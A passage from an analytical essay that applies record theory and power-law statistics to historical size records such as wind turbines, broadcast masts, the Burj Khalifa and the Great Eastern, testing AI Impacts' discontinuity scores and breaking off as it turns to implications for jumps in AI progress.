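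Commercial turbines took until about 1995 to exceed the Vermont machine's capacity and until about 2002 to exceed GROWIAN's. Manufacturers sold thousands of small turbines, learned which parts broke and then made the next model somewhat larger. That experience mattered because a turbine's blades bend with every rotation, hundreds of millions of times over their working life, and engineers in 1941 or 1983 knew little about how such large parts wear out. The later growth started from the small Danish machines, not the prototypes.

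At the start of 2026, the world's largest wind turbine was a 26-megawatt machine that Dongfang Electric had installed at a test site on the Chinese coast. It is also a prototype, but it was only a little larger than turbines that other manufacturers were testing.

### Broadcasting masts

A television signal travels roughly in a straight line, so the curve of the Earth limits how far it reaches. For an antenna at height h in metres, the distance to the horizon, allowing for a slight bending of the signal in the air, is about:

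distance in kilometres = 4.12 × √h

The area a mast covers grows with the square of the distance its signal reaches, and therefore in direct proportion to its height. Every extra metre adds about 53 square kilometres. In flat, thinly populated country, one very tall mast can replace several stations.

Masts are also cheap for their height because guy wires hold them upright. Wires attached at several levels carry most of the wind load to the ground, so the shaft can be equally slim all the way up. The KVLY-TV mast in North Dakota, finished in 1963, contained about 400 tonnes of steel, compared with 7,300 tonnes of iron in the Eiffel Tower, which is about half as tall. The mast cost about $500,000, and workers put it up in about a month.

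At 628.8 metres, the mast could reach about 33,500 square kilometres. The previous record, from 1962, belonged to a 533-metre television mast in Georgia. A linear trend starting with the Washington Monument reproduces AI Impacts' score:

prior rate = (533 − 169.3) / 78 = 4.66 metres a year

years ahead = (628.8 − 533) / 4.66 − 1 = 20

This trend mixes masts with towers and skyscrapers. If the trend starts in 1954, when a 480-metre mast in Oklahoma first took the record from the Empire State Building, the prior rate is 6.6 metres a year and the lead falls to 13 years.

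Other stations soon built masts almost as tall. A second mast in North Dakota, finished in 1966, was only about a metre shorter. But in 1965 American regulators adopted a presumption against masts taller than 2,000 feet (610 metres), because they endangered aircraft. Cable and satellite television later gave broadcasters other ways to reach distant viewers.

The mast that took the record in 1974, at Konstantynów in central Poland, broadcast Polish Radio on long wave, and the whole mast acted as the antenna. Such an antenna works well at about half the length of the radio wave, and making it taller brings no benefit. The station's frequency of 227 kilohertz corresponds to a wave of 1,322 metres, so the ideal height was around 660 metres, and the engineers built the mast to 646.4 metres.

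The Warsaw mast raised the height record by 17.6 metres after the previous record had stood for 11 years. It reached that height eight years later than the trend from 1884 would have predicted. The mast collapsed in August 1991 while workers were replacing its guy wires, and Polish Radio replaced it with two masts at another site, each about half as tall.

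## The statistics of records: why a maximum can jump while the trend does not

A size record depends only on the largest object, so one decision can move it. In the invented series below, builders finish one tower every ten years and make each five metres taller than the last, except in 1940, when a rich patron pays for a tower of 160 metres instead of 120.

| Year | New tower (m) | All-time record (m) |
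|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100 | 100 |
| 1910 | 105 | 105 |
| 1920 | 110 | 110 |
| 1930 | 115 | 115 |
| 1940 | 160 | 160 |
| 1950 | 125 | 160 |
| 1960 | 130 | 160 |
| 1970 | 135 | 160 |
| … | … | … |
| 2020 | 160 | 160 |
| 2030 | 165 | 165 |

The record jumps by 45 metres in 1940 and then stays the same for 90 years, although ordinary towers grow at the same pace throughout. By 1970, the patron's extra 40 metres have raised the average height of the eight towers by only 5 metres, but the record is 25 metres higher than it would have been without them.

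Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, describes such a series as a random staircase, which stays level for an unpredictable time and then jumps.

### How often records fall

Record theory, a branch of probability, begins with the simplest case, in which every size is an independent draw from the same distribution. If builders have finished n towers, each is equally likely to be the tallest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, as Krug shows in *Records in a changing world*:

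expected records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Ten draws produce about 2.9 records on average, counting the first. A hundred produce 5.2, and a thousand produce 7.5. These averages are the same for every continuous distribution.

Similar reasoning gives the chance that a record lasts. The tallest of the first 100 towers still holds the record when 1,000 have been built only if the tallest of all 1,000 is among the first 100, which has a 10 percent chance. Half of all records survive until the number of objects has doubled. The chance of survival falls so slowly that the average wait for the next record is infinite. A long plateau alone is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped.

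Records come more often if people build more each year. When the number of new objects grows by a steady percentage, the yearly chance of a record settles at:

chance of a record = growth rate / (1 + growth rate)

Auerbach and Wan (2018), in *Forecasting the Urban Skyline with Extreme Value Theory*, found that the number of skyscrapers completed each year had grown by about 8 percent a year since 1950. This implies a 7.4 percent chance of a new record each year, or an average of one record every 13.5 years. At that rate, five records would be expected from 1950 to 2017, and there were five: the World Trade Center, the Sears Tower, the Petronas Towers, Taipei 101 and the Burj Khalifa. With so few events, such a close match is partly luck. At the same rate, the chance of going 17 years without a record is 27 percent.

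### How large the jumps are

The shape of the distribution doesn't affect how often records fall, but it does affect how far each one exceeds the last. In a distribution with an exponential tail, the chance that an object exceeds size x falls by the same percentage with every extra metre. If a new tower has already passed the old record R, then:

chance of a margin above d = e^(−(R + d) / s) / e^(−R / s) = e^(−d / s)

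With an exponential tail, a new record beats the old one by s on average, whether the old record was 200 metres or 800. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains that the margins shrink over time if the tail is thinner than exponential, as in a normal distribution, and grow if it is thicker.

The nine building records from the Metropolitan Life Tower to Taipei 101 exceeded their predecessors by an average of 36 metres. If the distribution of building heights had an exponential tail with that average margin, a new record would have had about a one in 7,000 chance of exceeding the old one by 319 metres or more, as the Burj Khalifa did. Either the tail is much thicker than that, or the Burj Khalifa was not a random draw from the same distribution.

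A power-law tail is thicker. The share of objects larger than x is:

share larger than x = C × x^(−a)

Here C is a constant and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means that giants are more common. The chance that a new object exceeds the old record R is C × R^(−a), and the chance that it exceeds r times the old record is C × (r × R)^(−a). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a new record beats the old one by at least a factor r:

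chance = C × (r × R)^(−a) / (C × R^(−a)) = r^(−a)

The constant and the old record both cancel, so the same rule applies at every size. The table gives the chance of a jump at least as large as each of five well-known ones.

| Record | Factor over old record | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 5 | a = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Eastern (tonnage) | 5.97 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 4.81 | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.04% | 0.002% |
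| Eiffel Tower | 1.77 | 32% | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| Burj Khalifa | 1.63 | 38% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| HMS Warrior (tonnage) | 1.43 | 49% | 35% | 17% | 8% |

These chances apply to a single record, but people usually notice the largest jump in a whole series. The Burj Khalifa was the tenth building record after the Singer Building. With an exponent of 5, the chance that at least one of ten records makes a jump as large as the Burj Khalifa's is 1 − 0.912^10, or 60 percent. With an exponent of 7, it is 29 percent.

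### Which exponents fit buildings and ships

Batty, Carvalho and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling and allometry in the building geometries of Greater London*, ranked the world's 200 tallest buildings by height. Their fit implies a tail exponent of about 6.2 and explains 99.5 percent of the variation, but that percentage is less impressive because ranked data tend to fall close to a smooth line.

Their exponents for single cities are lower, at 3.5 for London, 2.7 for Tokyo and 2.1 for New York. But these samples include 1,000 to 2,400 buildings per city, so they extend much further down into ordinary heights. The data for Tokyo and New York also curve like a lognormal distribution, whose tail gets steadily thinner towards the top. An exponent from the lower part of such a curve would greatly overstate the chance of record towers.

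The records themselves give another estimate. In a power-law distribution, the ratios between successive records are independent and all follow the r^(−a) rule, as Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026) use in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*. The average logarithm of the ratio is then 1/a, so for the ten building records after the Singer Building:

a = 10 / ln(828 / 186.57) = 6.7

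With ten records, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about 2. The estimate also includes the very jump it is used to judge. Without the Burj Khalifa, the exponent is 9.0, and a jump as large as the Burj Khalifa's has only a 1.3 percent chance per record. Auerbach and Wan's data imply an exponent of 5. The evidence on buildings therefore favours an exponent between 5 and 9, and for most of that range a jump like the Burj Khalifa's is unusual but not extraordinary.

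For ships, exponents of 2 and 3 are only illustrations, but there is an argument for values this low. If ships keep the same shape, tonnage grows with the cube of length, so the exponent for tonnage is a third of the exponent for length. If ship lengths had the same kind of tail as the heights of the tallest buildings, with an exponent of 5 to 7, the exponent for tonnage would be 1.7 to 2.3. The chance of a jump as large as the Great Eastern's would then be 1.5 to 5 percent.

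AI Impacts lists 18 new naval tonnage records between the Sovereign of the Seas in 1637 and the Marlborough in 1855, none more than 21 percent above the previous one. For these records, the same formula gives a very different exponent, about 19. The chance of a jump like the Great Eastern's is then about one in a thousand trillion, so the ship's size was plainly not a chance extreme from the distribution that produced wooden warships.

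### A forecast of skyscraper heights

Auerbach and Wan used the statistics of extremes to forecast the tallest building in 2050. Their data come from the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, which listed 3,251 skyscrapers of more than 150 metres and 40 floors at the end of 2017. The number of these skyscrapers was growing by 8 percent a year, and they first extrapolated that rate to get 41,000 by 2050.

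They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the heights of buildings above 225 metres. Extreme value theory shows that this family of curves describes the excess over a high threshold for a wide range of distributions:

chance of exceeding x = (1 + shape × (x − 225) / scale)^(−1 / shape)

A shape parameter of zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive one gives a tail that approaches a power law with exponent 1/shape. Auerbach and Wan estimated a shape parameter near zero when they included everything above 150 metres. The estimate settled at about 0.2 for cutoffs above 225 metres, which implies an exponent of 5.

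The same curve fitted buildings from six successive periods since 1950. The median height of buildings above 225 metres rose by only 0.19 metres a year, which was not statistically significant. Auerbach and Wan concluded that the record had risen because there were more skyscrapers, not because builders were making the typical one taller. Sabhapandit's general rule for power-law tails is that the typical maximum of N draws grows as N^(1/a). With a = 5, ten times as many buildings raise the typical maximum by 58 percent.

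To forecast the record, Auerbach and Wan drew about 8,400 heights from the fitted curve, kept the tallest and repeated this a thousand times. They predict that the tallest building in 2050 will be 1,134 metres high. They put the chance of a new record at almost 100 percent, of passing 1,000 metres at 77 percent and of passing a mile (1,609 metres) at 9 percent. They expect the number of floors to increase more slowly than height, with a mile-high tower having about 250 floors, half as many as Frank Lloyd Wright planned for one in 1957.

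A test of the method used the data available in 1984, when the tallest building was 442 metres tall. The model's median forecast for 2017 was 924 metres, about 12 percent above the actual 828. This was a success, because extending the record series alone would have given a much lower forecast. But it is one test of one maximum, and the simulated heights varied widely.

The number of very tall buildings in the forecast is doubtful. The forecast draws 8,400 heights, which assumes that 22 percent of new skyscrapers will exceed 225 metres, but in the paper's own count only 325 existing skyscrapers, or 10 percent, are that tall. If the share is 10 percent, a curve that closely reproduces the published forecasts gives a median height of about 980 metres for the tallest building, and the chance of passing 1,000 metres falls to a little under half.

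The same curve can be compared with the skyscrapers completed since 2017. At 8 percent growth, builders would complete about 3,250 above 150 metres by the end of 2026. The median forecast for the tallest of these is about 720 metres with the higher share and 620 metres with the lower. The actual tallest is Merdeka 118 in Kuala Lumpur, at 678.9 metres, completed in 2024 according to The B1M. The Burj Khalifa still holds the record, but this does not count against the model, because the chance of a new record by now was only 13 to 27 percent.

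Near misses are a further check. With an exponent of 5, a building that passes 80 percent of the record has a chance of 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of breaking it, so on average two should fall short for each one that succeeds. So far, Merdeka 118 is the only other completed building taller than 80 percent of the Burj Khalifa's height. The Shanghai Tower, at 632 metres in The Skyscraper Center's list, falls just below that.

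For the next few years, buildings already under construction are a better guide to new height records than any fitted curve. The World Economic Forum's *Bigger and bolder* (2020) counted 132 skyscrapers of at least 300 metres under construction, including the Jeddah Tower, and called the pipeline very predictable. Completion dates are less predictable. Auerbach and Wan expected the Jeddah Tower to open in 2020, but it is still under construction. At 1,000 metres, it would be 1.21 times as tall as the current record holder. With an exponent of 5, 39 percent of new records are jumps at least that large.

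### Where the theory fails

Builders do not choose heights at random. Auerbach and Wan admit that skyscrapers finished in the same city at the same time are not independent, because they face the same rents, laws and credit conditions. They cite Barr's research to argue that projects in different cities and periods are largely independent, but Barr also found that builders in New York and Chicago responded to each other's heights.

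A more serious problem is that some builders look up the record before they choose a height. In the race of 1929 to 1931, builders set the margins by deliberately overbuilding, so those margins are weak evidence about the upper tail of ordinary building heights. Rivals who cannot win may also choose a much lower height, which leaves a gap just below the record.

Ship designers often start from the previous ship and change it a little. A random walk, in which each size equals the last one plus a random step up or down, models this better than independent draws do. Wergen reports that a walk of 100 steps produces about 11 records on average, compared with about five for 100 independent draws. Each new record in a walk exceeds the previous record by no more than one step, so when designers copy their predecessors, one would expect a long series of small records like the navy's.

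The distribution of heights can also shift. In the downtown areas covered by *Urban Skylines* (2015), average building height rises with a city's population to the power 0.34, so a city with twice the population has buildings about 27 percent taller on average. This result comes from comparing different cities, but it suggests that the distribution shifts as a city grows.

Krug describes how the statistician Yang tested for such a shift in sport. Yang estimated that the population supplying Olympic athletes grew by about 8 percent between Games. This growth was too small to explain how often athletes broke records, so performances themselves must have been improving. A later model assumes that the average improves by an amount c with each draw. For one common bell-shaped distribution with spread b, the chance of a record then settles at 1 − e^(−c/b). If the average improves by a tenth of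 the spread each time, about 9.5 percent of draws set records, however many came before.

For skyscrapers, this test cannot show whether more buildings are going up or buildings are getting taller. If every building becomes k times as tall and the tail is a pure power law with exponent a, the number above 225 metres rises by a factor of k^a, but the distribution of heights above 225 metres stays the same. With an exponent of 5, heights that grow by 1.6 percent a year produce the same 8 percent growth in numbers. Auerbach and Wan's stable distribution is therefore weaker evidence than they suggest that typical buildings have not become taller. Testing that would require a count of all buildings, including small ones.

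A power law cannot describe building heights indefinitely, because its tail has no upper limit and real buildings do. Auerbach and Wan accept this, and argue that engineers have been able to build mile-high towers since the mid-twentieth century but that such towers would not make money. The Jeddah Tower was first planned to be a mile high, but its developers cut the height by more than a third after the 2008 recession. If cost sets a firm ceiling, the margins between successive records should shrink as heights approach it, and a forecast from past heights will be too high.

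### How long a record should stand

The years-ahead formula also predicts a standing time. Suppose the old record M₀ dates from year t₀, a new record M₁ arrives in year t₁, and the earlier records had been growing by g a year. If later objects follow the old line as though the new record had never happened, they reach its size in the year:

t₀ + (M₁ − M₀) / g

Subtracting the year of the new record gives:

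predicted standing time = (M₁ − M₀) / g − (t₁ − t₀) = years ahead

The right-hand side is the formula for the size of a discontinuity. For exponential growth, replacing sizes with their logarithms gives the same result. In the invented series, the tower of 1940 is (160 − 115) / 0.5 − 10 = 80 years ahead, and ordinary towers equal it in 2020. It keeps the record for ten more years only because builders finish one tower a decade.

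A prediction of this kind is no more reliable than the trend line it is based on. The two trends that AI Impacts tried for the Great Eastern predict standing times about 400 years apart.

Record theory gives another possible trend line for the Burj Khalifa. If the number of skyscrapers grows by 8 percent a year and the exponent is 5, the typical maximum grows by about 1.6 percent a year. At that rate, the increase in height from Taipei 101 to the Burj Khalifa would take 32 years, but the buildings were five years apart.

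| Record and trend line | Years ahead | Year the old line reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Great Eastern, exponential from 1637 (tonnage) | 416 | 2274 |
| Great Eastern, hyperbolic (tonnage) | 11 | 1869 |
| Eiffel Tower, linear from 10,000 BC | 9,450 | about 11,340 |
| Eiffel Tower, linear from 1874 | 54 | 1943 |
| Burj Khalifa, linear from 1908 | 90 | 2099 |
| Burj Khalifa, exponential from 1908 | 41 | 2050 |
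| Burj Khalifa, more buildings from one distribution | 27 | 2036 |

The predicted and measured times agree only if growth returns to the old line. If the builders in the invented series had instead made the next tower five metres taller than the patron's, it would have reached 165 metres in 1950, and the 1940 record would have stood for ten years rather than 90.

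## How to tell a one-off record from a change in trend

Four tests can help show whether, after a record, everyone else went on building as before. The simplest is to compare how long the record stood with its years-ahead score, which is also a forecast of how long it would stand. The others are to remove the record from its series, to look at the objects just below it in size, and to compare growth before and after it.

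### Predicted and actual standing time

If a record was broken much sooner than predicted, either growth sped up or the estimate of the earlier growth rate was too low. If it was broken at about the predicted time, that fits a one-off record. If it lasted much longer than predicted, that suggests demand for such large objects fell.

The Chrysler Building took the height record from the Eiffel Tower in 1930, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Smithsonian Magazine lists the Empire State Building as the tallest building from 1931 to 1970, when the first World Trade Center tower surpassed it while still under construction.

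| Record | Series and start of trend | Predicted (years) | Actual (years) | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | structures, 10,000 BC | 8,510 | 40 | Meidum Pyramid |
| Great Pyramid, 2570 BC | structures, Djoser | 9 to 39 | about 3,880 | Lincoln Cathedral, 1311 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | warships, 1637 | 416 | 43 | Celtic, 1901 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | passenger steamers, 1838 | 30 to 39 | 43 | Celtic, 1901 |
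| HMS Warrior, 1860 | warships, 1637 | 77 | 3 | HMS Achilles, 1863 |
| Washington Monument, 1884 | all-time structures, 10,000 BC | 106 | 5 | Eiffel Tower, 1889 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | all-time structures, 10,000 BC | 9,449 | 41 | Chrysler Building, 1930 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | standing structures, 1874 | 54 | 41 | Chrysler Building, 1930 |
| Singer Building, 1908 | buildings, 1221 | 383 | 1 | Metropolitan Life Tower, 1909 |
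| Empire State Building, 1931 | buildings, 1908 | 10 | 39 | World Trade Center, 1970 |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | all structures, 1884 | 19 | 23 | Oklahoma television mast, 1954 |
| Smith-Putnam wind turbine, 1941 | capacity, 1888 | 41 | about 37 | government prototypes, late 1970s |
| Hughes H-4, 1947 | wingspan, 1903 | 20 | 72 | Stratolaunch, 2019 |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | buildings, 1908 | 90 | 17 so far | – |

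Whether a record looks like a one-off or a change in trend can depend heavily on the baseline. The Eiffel Tower's record lasted 41 years. That is three-quarters of the time predicted from the trend since 1874, which makes the tower look like a one-off, but less than half a percent of the time predicted from the trend since 10,000 BC, which makes it look like the start of much faster growth.

When a record is broken earlier than past growth would suggest, the growth of similar objects just before it helps to show why. Liners had been growing several times faster than warships well before the Great Eastern, and New York's office towers were already gaining almost three metres a year in the 1890s. Much of the gap between the earlier trend and the record, for both the Great Eastern and the Singer Building, therefore comes from using a past growth rate that was too low. Nothing in the height series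 before Djoser's pyramid was growing quickly, so in that case growth itself sped up.

Khufu's Great Pyramid outlasted its predicted time as record holder by the most. AI Impacts does not list it as a discontinuity, and it was only 9 years ahead of the trend that began with Djoser if the Bent Pyramid held the previous record, or 39 years if the equally tall Red Pyramid did. Its record stood for almost four thousand years because later kings spent their resources on other things. Similarly, the H-4's record lasted more than three times as long as predicted because nobody needed a wider aircraft. The Empire State Building's record lasted four times as long as predicted among buildings, but close to the predicted time among all structures, because broadcasters had a reason to build high when developers did not.

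The main weakness of judging a record by how long it stands is that this time varies widely by luck. If the chance of a new record is 7.4 percent a year, as the growth in the number of skyscrapers implies, about 7 percent of records are broken within a year and 5 percent last 39 years or more, even if conditions don't change. A record that lasts twice or half as long as predicted is therefore only weak evidence that something was wrong with the old trend line, while a hundredfold mismatch, as with Djoser's pyramid, is strong evidence.

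### Removing the record

The second method is to remove the record holder, rebuild the record series without it, and check whether the trend still changes at the same date. For the Great Eastern, that leaves the largest other liners. *The Great Ocean Liners* gives the gross tonnage of several, including the Mauretania of 1907.

| Period | Largest liners other than the Great Eastern | Gross tons | Growth a year |
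|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–1857 | Great Western to Adriatic | 1,340 to 3,670 | 5.4% |
| 1857–1889 | Adriatic to City of Paris | 3,670 to 10,499 | 3.3% |
| 1889–1907 | City of Paris to Mauretania | 10,499 to 31,938 | 6.4% |

The Great Eastern was a one-off by the test of whether other liners grew faster after it. Their size increased more slowly in the three decades after the ship than in the two decades before it, and growth sped up only from about 1890, shortly after the ship was scrapped. In *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, Sempere attributes the steady growth after the Great Eastern to competition between liner companies.

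It makes little sense to remove one of Brunel's outsized ships while starting the baseline in 1843 with another, the Great Britain. Starting there gives growth of only 0.8 percent a year before 1857, which makes the later 3.3 percent look like a speed-up. If the series starts in 1838, also removing the Great Britain does not change the average growth rate, because the rate depends only on the first and last ships.

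When growth has really changed, removing the record passes the jump on to the next object. Without HMS Warrior and its sister ship, HMS Black Prince, the next record is HMS Achilles, at 6,121 tons:

years ahead = ln(6,121 / 4,236) / 0.00459 − 3 = 77

That is the same as Warrior's score. If Djoser's pyramid is left out, the Meidum Pyramid is about 10,900 years ahead of the old trend, further ahead than Djoser's pyramid was.

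The Eiffel Tower falls between these cases. Without it, the next tallest freestanding structure after the Washington Monument would have been the Singer Building, which came 16 years later than the 1874 to 1884 trend implied. Record heights, still excluding the tower, then rose by 6 metres a year between 1908 and 1930. The trend did change, but office buildings caused the change, 19 years after the tower was built.

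If you delete a tower from a list, its influence on later buildings remains in the data. Walter Chrysler wanted to beat the Eiffel Tower, so his building might have been lower without it. When several giants come from one decision, it is also unclear how many to remove. The yard that built the tanker Batillus built three sister ships to the same design, so deleting only the Batillus would leave the series almost unchanged. For the pyramids, someone could reasonably remove a single pyramid, all of Sneferu's, or all of the Old Kingdom's.

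### The second-largest object and the top 100

After a one-off record, the gap between the largest object and the next largest closes slowly. Researchers can measure this by tracking the size of the second-largest object, or the average size of the hundred largest, because a single project can change these figures only a little.

For the Burj Khalifa, *CTBUH Data Handbook* (Kim, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) gives the heights. CTBUH is the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat. The second-tallest building was 452 metres tall in 1998, when the twin Petronas Towers shared the record, and 492 metres in 2009, an average rise of 3.6 metres a year. The second-tallest height then reached 601 metres with the clock tower in Mecca in 2012, 632 with the Shanghai Tower in 2015 and 678.9 with Merdeka 118 in Kuala Lumpur in 2023. From 2009 to 2026, it rose by an average of 11 metres a year.

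The world's second-tallest building was 61 percent as tall as the Burj Khalifa in 2010 and is 82 percent as tall now. At that pace, the second-tallest building would reach the Burj Khalifa's 828 metres in about 2040, thirty years after that tower's opening rather than ninety.

The wider averages changed at about the same time. Figures up to 2018 come from CTBUH's *The Global Tall Building Picture* (2019). Those for 2023 and 2024 come from Elevator World's *Year in Review* and *CTBUH 2025 Trends & Forecasts*.

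| Year | Average of the 100 tallest buildings (m) | New buildings of 200 m or more | Average height of the new buildings (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 283 | 22 | 228 |
| 2005 | 292 | 31 | 228 |
| 2009 | 307 | 54 | 229 |
| 2010 | 323 | 72 | 256 |
| 2014 | 350 | 103 | 241 |
| 2018 | 381 | 143 | 247 |
| 2023 | 409.7 | 177 | 242.9 |
| 2024 | 410.5 | 123 | 230.4 |

The average height of the hundred tallest buildings rose by 3 metres a year from 2001 to 2009 and by just over 7 metres a year from 2010 to 2018. In 2010 alone it rose by 16 metres. The Burj Khalifa accounts for only five or six of those metres, since it replaced just one building, less than 284 metres tall, on a list of a hundred. Growth has been slower since 2018, and the average barely moved in 2024, although CVU (2026), as the council is now called, reports that the average reached a new high at the end of 2025.

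Tall buildings therefore did start to grow faster at about the time the Burj Khalifa opened. The Burj Khalifa probably did not cause this. According to CTBUH (2023), a building of at least 200 metres took 4.3 years to complete in 2010, so developers had started most of the towers finished by 2013 before it opened. Its announcement in 2003 could have encouraged some of them, but the number of buildings offers a better explanation. The world had about 613 buildings of at least 200 metres in 2010 and 1,478 in 2018. If heights follow a power law with an exponent of 5, this increase alone should raise the average of the top hundred by a factor of:

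(1,478 / 613)^(1/5) = 1.19

The rule predicts 385 metres for 2018, and the actual figure was 381. It is less accurate for 2001 to 2009, where it predicts 322 metres and the actual average was 307.

The test's main weakness is that the average height of the hundred tallest buildings rises when people build more, even if they design no differently. The average height of new buildings above a fixed threshold has hardly changed since 2001, but if the tallest buildings' heights follow a power law, this average would stay flat even if every building became taller. Together, the two averages show that there are more very tall buildings, but not whether the typical building has become taller.

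The height of the hundredth-tallest building is another useful measure, because a single new record holder, however tall, moves the buildings below it down only one place. That height rose from 284.4 metres in 2013 to 291.6 in 2014, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *2014 Was Impressive, and 2015 Will Be Even More So*.

The height of the second-tallest building depends more on a single project. In Merdeka 118, 176 metres of the height is above the top floor, and The B1M notes that a restaurant in the Shanghai Tower is more than 50 metres higher than any occupied floor in Merdeka 118. The measure also jumps when a new building takes the record. Once the Jeddah Tower passes the Burj Khalifa, the second-tallest height will rise from 679 metres to 828, even though no one will have built a new tower of that height.

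Lists of historic liners cover leading ships rather than fleet averages, so we compare the record ship with the second-largest. In 1858 the Adriatic had 19 percent of the Great Eastern's gross tonnage. The City of Paris had 56 percent in 1889, and the Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse had 76 percent in 1897. Other ships took four decades to catch up, as one would expect if the Great Eastern was a one-off. By contrast, there were 133 container ships of 18,000 TEU or more by 2021, too many for a single order to have produced the change.

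### Growth before and after

The last test compares the growth rate up to the old record with the growth rate from the new record onwards. The jump itself belongs to neither period. For HMS Warrior, using the faster growth of warships since 1839 as the baseline:

before: ln(4,236 / 3,104) / 21 = 1.5 percent a year

after: ln(8,946 / 6,039) / 16 = 2.5 percent a year

The record tonnage of warships grew faster after Warrior, even without counting Warrior's own jump. Including the jump would raise the later rate to 4.7 percent and make a one-off look like faster growth. Measuring the prior rate from 1637 gives 0.46 percent and makes the acceleration look much larger, but most of that difference arose before anyone built an iron warship.

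The result can depend heavily on where the later period ends.

| Record | Growth before | Growth after | End of later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 0.016% a year | 1.1% a year | Great Pyramid, 2570 BC |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 0.016% a year | 0.024% a year | Lincoln Cathedral, 1311 |
| Eiffel Tower (standing, from 1874) | 2.2 m a year | 1.9 m a year | Empire State Building, 1931 |
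| Singer Building | about 0.05 m a year | 3.4 m a year | Taipei 101, 2004 |
| Empire State Building (buildings) | 5.9 m a year | 1.4 m a year | Sears Tower, 1974 |
| KVLY-TV mast | 4.7 m a year | 1.6 m a year | Warsaw mast, 1974 |

After Djoser's pyramid, record heights grew 67 times as fast as before if the comparison stops at the Great Pyramid, but only one and a half times as fast if it runs to Lincoln Cathedral. Both figures are correct, because record heights rose quickly in Egypt for eighty years and then stopped rising for nearly four millennia.

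A record series also shows no growth while one record stands, so the growth rate since the Burj Khalifa is zero so far. If the Jeddah Tower reaches 1,000 metres in 2028, that rate will become 9 metres a year, compared with 3.4 before the Burj Khalifa, and this one building will change the test's result from "slower" to "much faster".

### Fourteen trends out of fifteen

Grace looked for a link between discontinuities and faster growth across all 38 of AI Impacts' trends. At a glance, she found at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggested that a discontinuity may be a sign of more fast progress to come, but she had not measured the changes carefully and wanted the finding checked before anyone relied on it.

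Discontinuities and sharp changes in growth are strongly linked, if the counts are right. At least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity also had a sharp change in growth, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity.

But the finding gives the share of changes in growth that came with a jump. A person who has just seen a jump needs the reverse, the share of jumps that come with a change in growth. Grace counted more than two discontinuities per trend on average, so there were more than 76 in total. Her finding establishes only that at least 14 of them coincided with a change in growth. That is fewer than one in five, but the true share may be much higher.

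Part of the link is also arithmetic. Suppose growth becomes k times as fast, and the next record comes T years after the last one. The formula then gives:

years ahead = k × T − T = (k − 1) × T

If the growth rate triples and the next record comes five years later, that record is ten years ahead of the old trend and counts as a discontinuity, even though nobody made an unusual leap. Where records are rare, almost any sharp acceleration will produce a discontinuity. AI Impacts also started a new, faster trend only after two discontinuities in a row, so its method tends to place discontinuities at the start of faster growth.

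In size records, discontinuities outnumber changes in trend. AI Impacts divided the all-time structure series into four trends, and therefore three changes, and found six discontinuities. It divided the building and warship tonnage series into two trends each, and found five discontinuities in the first and eleven in the second. Even if each of the five changes in trend began with a discontinuity, 17 of the 22 discontinuities did not start a new trend.

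The five size events that Grace judged robust divide as follows:

| Record | Standing time | Series without it | Objects just below it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | far shorter than predicted | jump passes to Meidum | overtook it in 40 years | faster growth, for about 80 years |
| HMS Warrior | far shorter than predicted | jump passes to other iron warships | overtook it in 3 years | change in trend, already under way |
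| Great Eastern | close, on the steamer trend | no faster until about 1890 | 56% of its tonnage after 31 years | one-off |
| Eiffel Tower | close, on the trend from 1874 | bends after 19 years | 80% of its height after 24 years | one-off, followed by a separate change |
| Burj Khalifa | unknown | faster growth | 82% of its height after 13 years | large project on top of a building boom |

Among the less robust cases, the Singer Building and the Metropolitan Life Tower are part of a change in trend that began earlier with steel-framed offices. The Smith-Putnam turbine and the H-4 were one-offs. The Washington Monument and the three churches in the standing series are neither, because their scores come from dividing a gain of a few metres by a past growth rate near zero.

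### What can be known early

On the day a record is set, the only evidence available is how far it exceeds the previous record and which projects are under way. Orders can show whether others of similar size are likely to follow. In 1966, shipowners had already ordered thirteen tankers larger than the record-holding Tokyo Maru, so readers of the shipping press could tell it was not a one-off. In 1858, no other owner had ordered a ship close to the size of the Great Eastern.

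Plans for buildings are less reliable than orders for ships. Developers in Suzhou began a 729-metre tower that would now be the second-tallest building in the world if they had not cut its height. *Tall Tales of Transformation* found that construction had also stopped indefinitely on more than half of the buildings that lost at least 30 percent of their planned height. In early 2025, Elevator World counted a record 260 stalled projects of at least 200 metres, 190 of them in China. The Burj Azizi, a tower planned at 725 metres, is under construction in Dubai, and CVU treats it and the Jeddah Tower as signs of lasting confidence in extreme height.

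A change in trend can become obvious within a few years. Warrior lost its record after three years and the Singer Building after one, both to larger objects that other builders had produced by the same methods. A one-off takes much longer to recognise, because a lack of rivals in the first decade may only mean that they take a long time to build. The top-hundred average and the second-largest object become useful after perhaps five to ten years. For the Great Eastern, removing the record and comparing growth rates gave a clear answer only after about thirty years, and how long its record would stand was not known until 1901, thirteen years after its owners sold it for scrap.

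## What size records imply for jumps in AI progress

In AI Impacts' sample, records for object size jumped more often than most other measures. Grace counted more than five discontinuities per trend for object sizes, compared with about two per trend overall. Whether that figure applies to AI depends on why sizes jump so often and whether AI ability resembles size.

### Jumps by type of measure

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to the purpose of the work:

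- A feature is good to have but is far from the whole purpose of most such projects. Ship size is a feature, because owners want cheap and reliable transport.
- A performance proxy comes close to the purpose, such as the cotton one person can gin in a day.
- A value proxy also takes account of costs, such as the real price of books.

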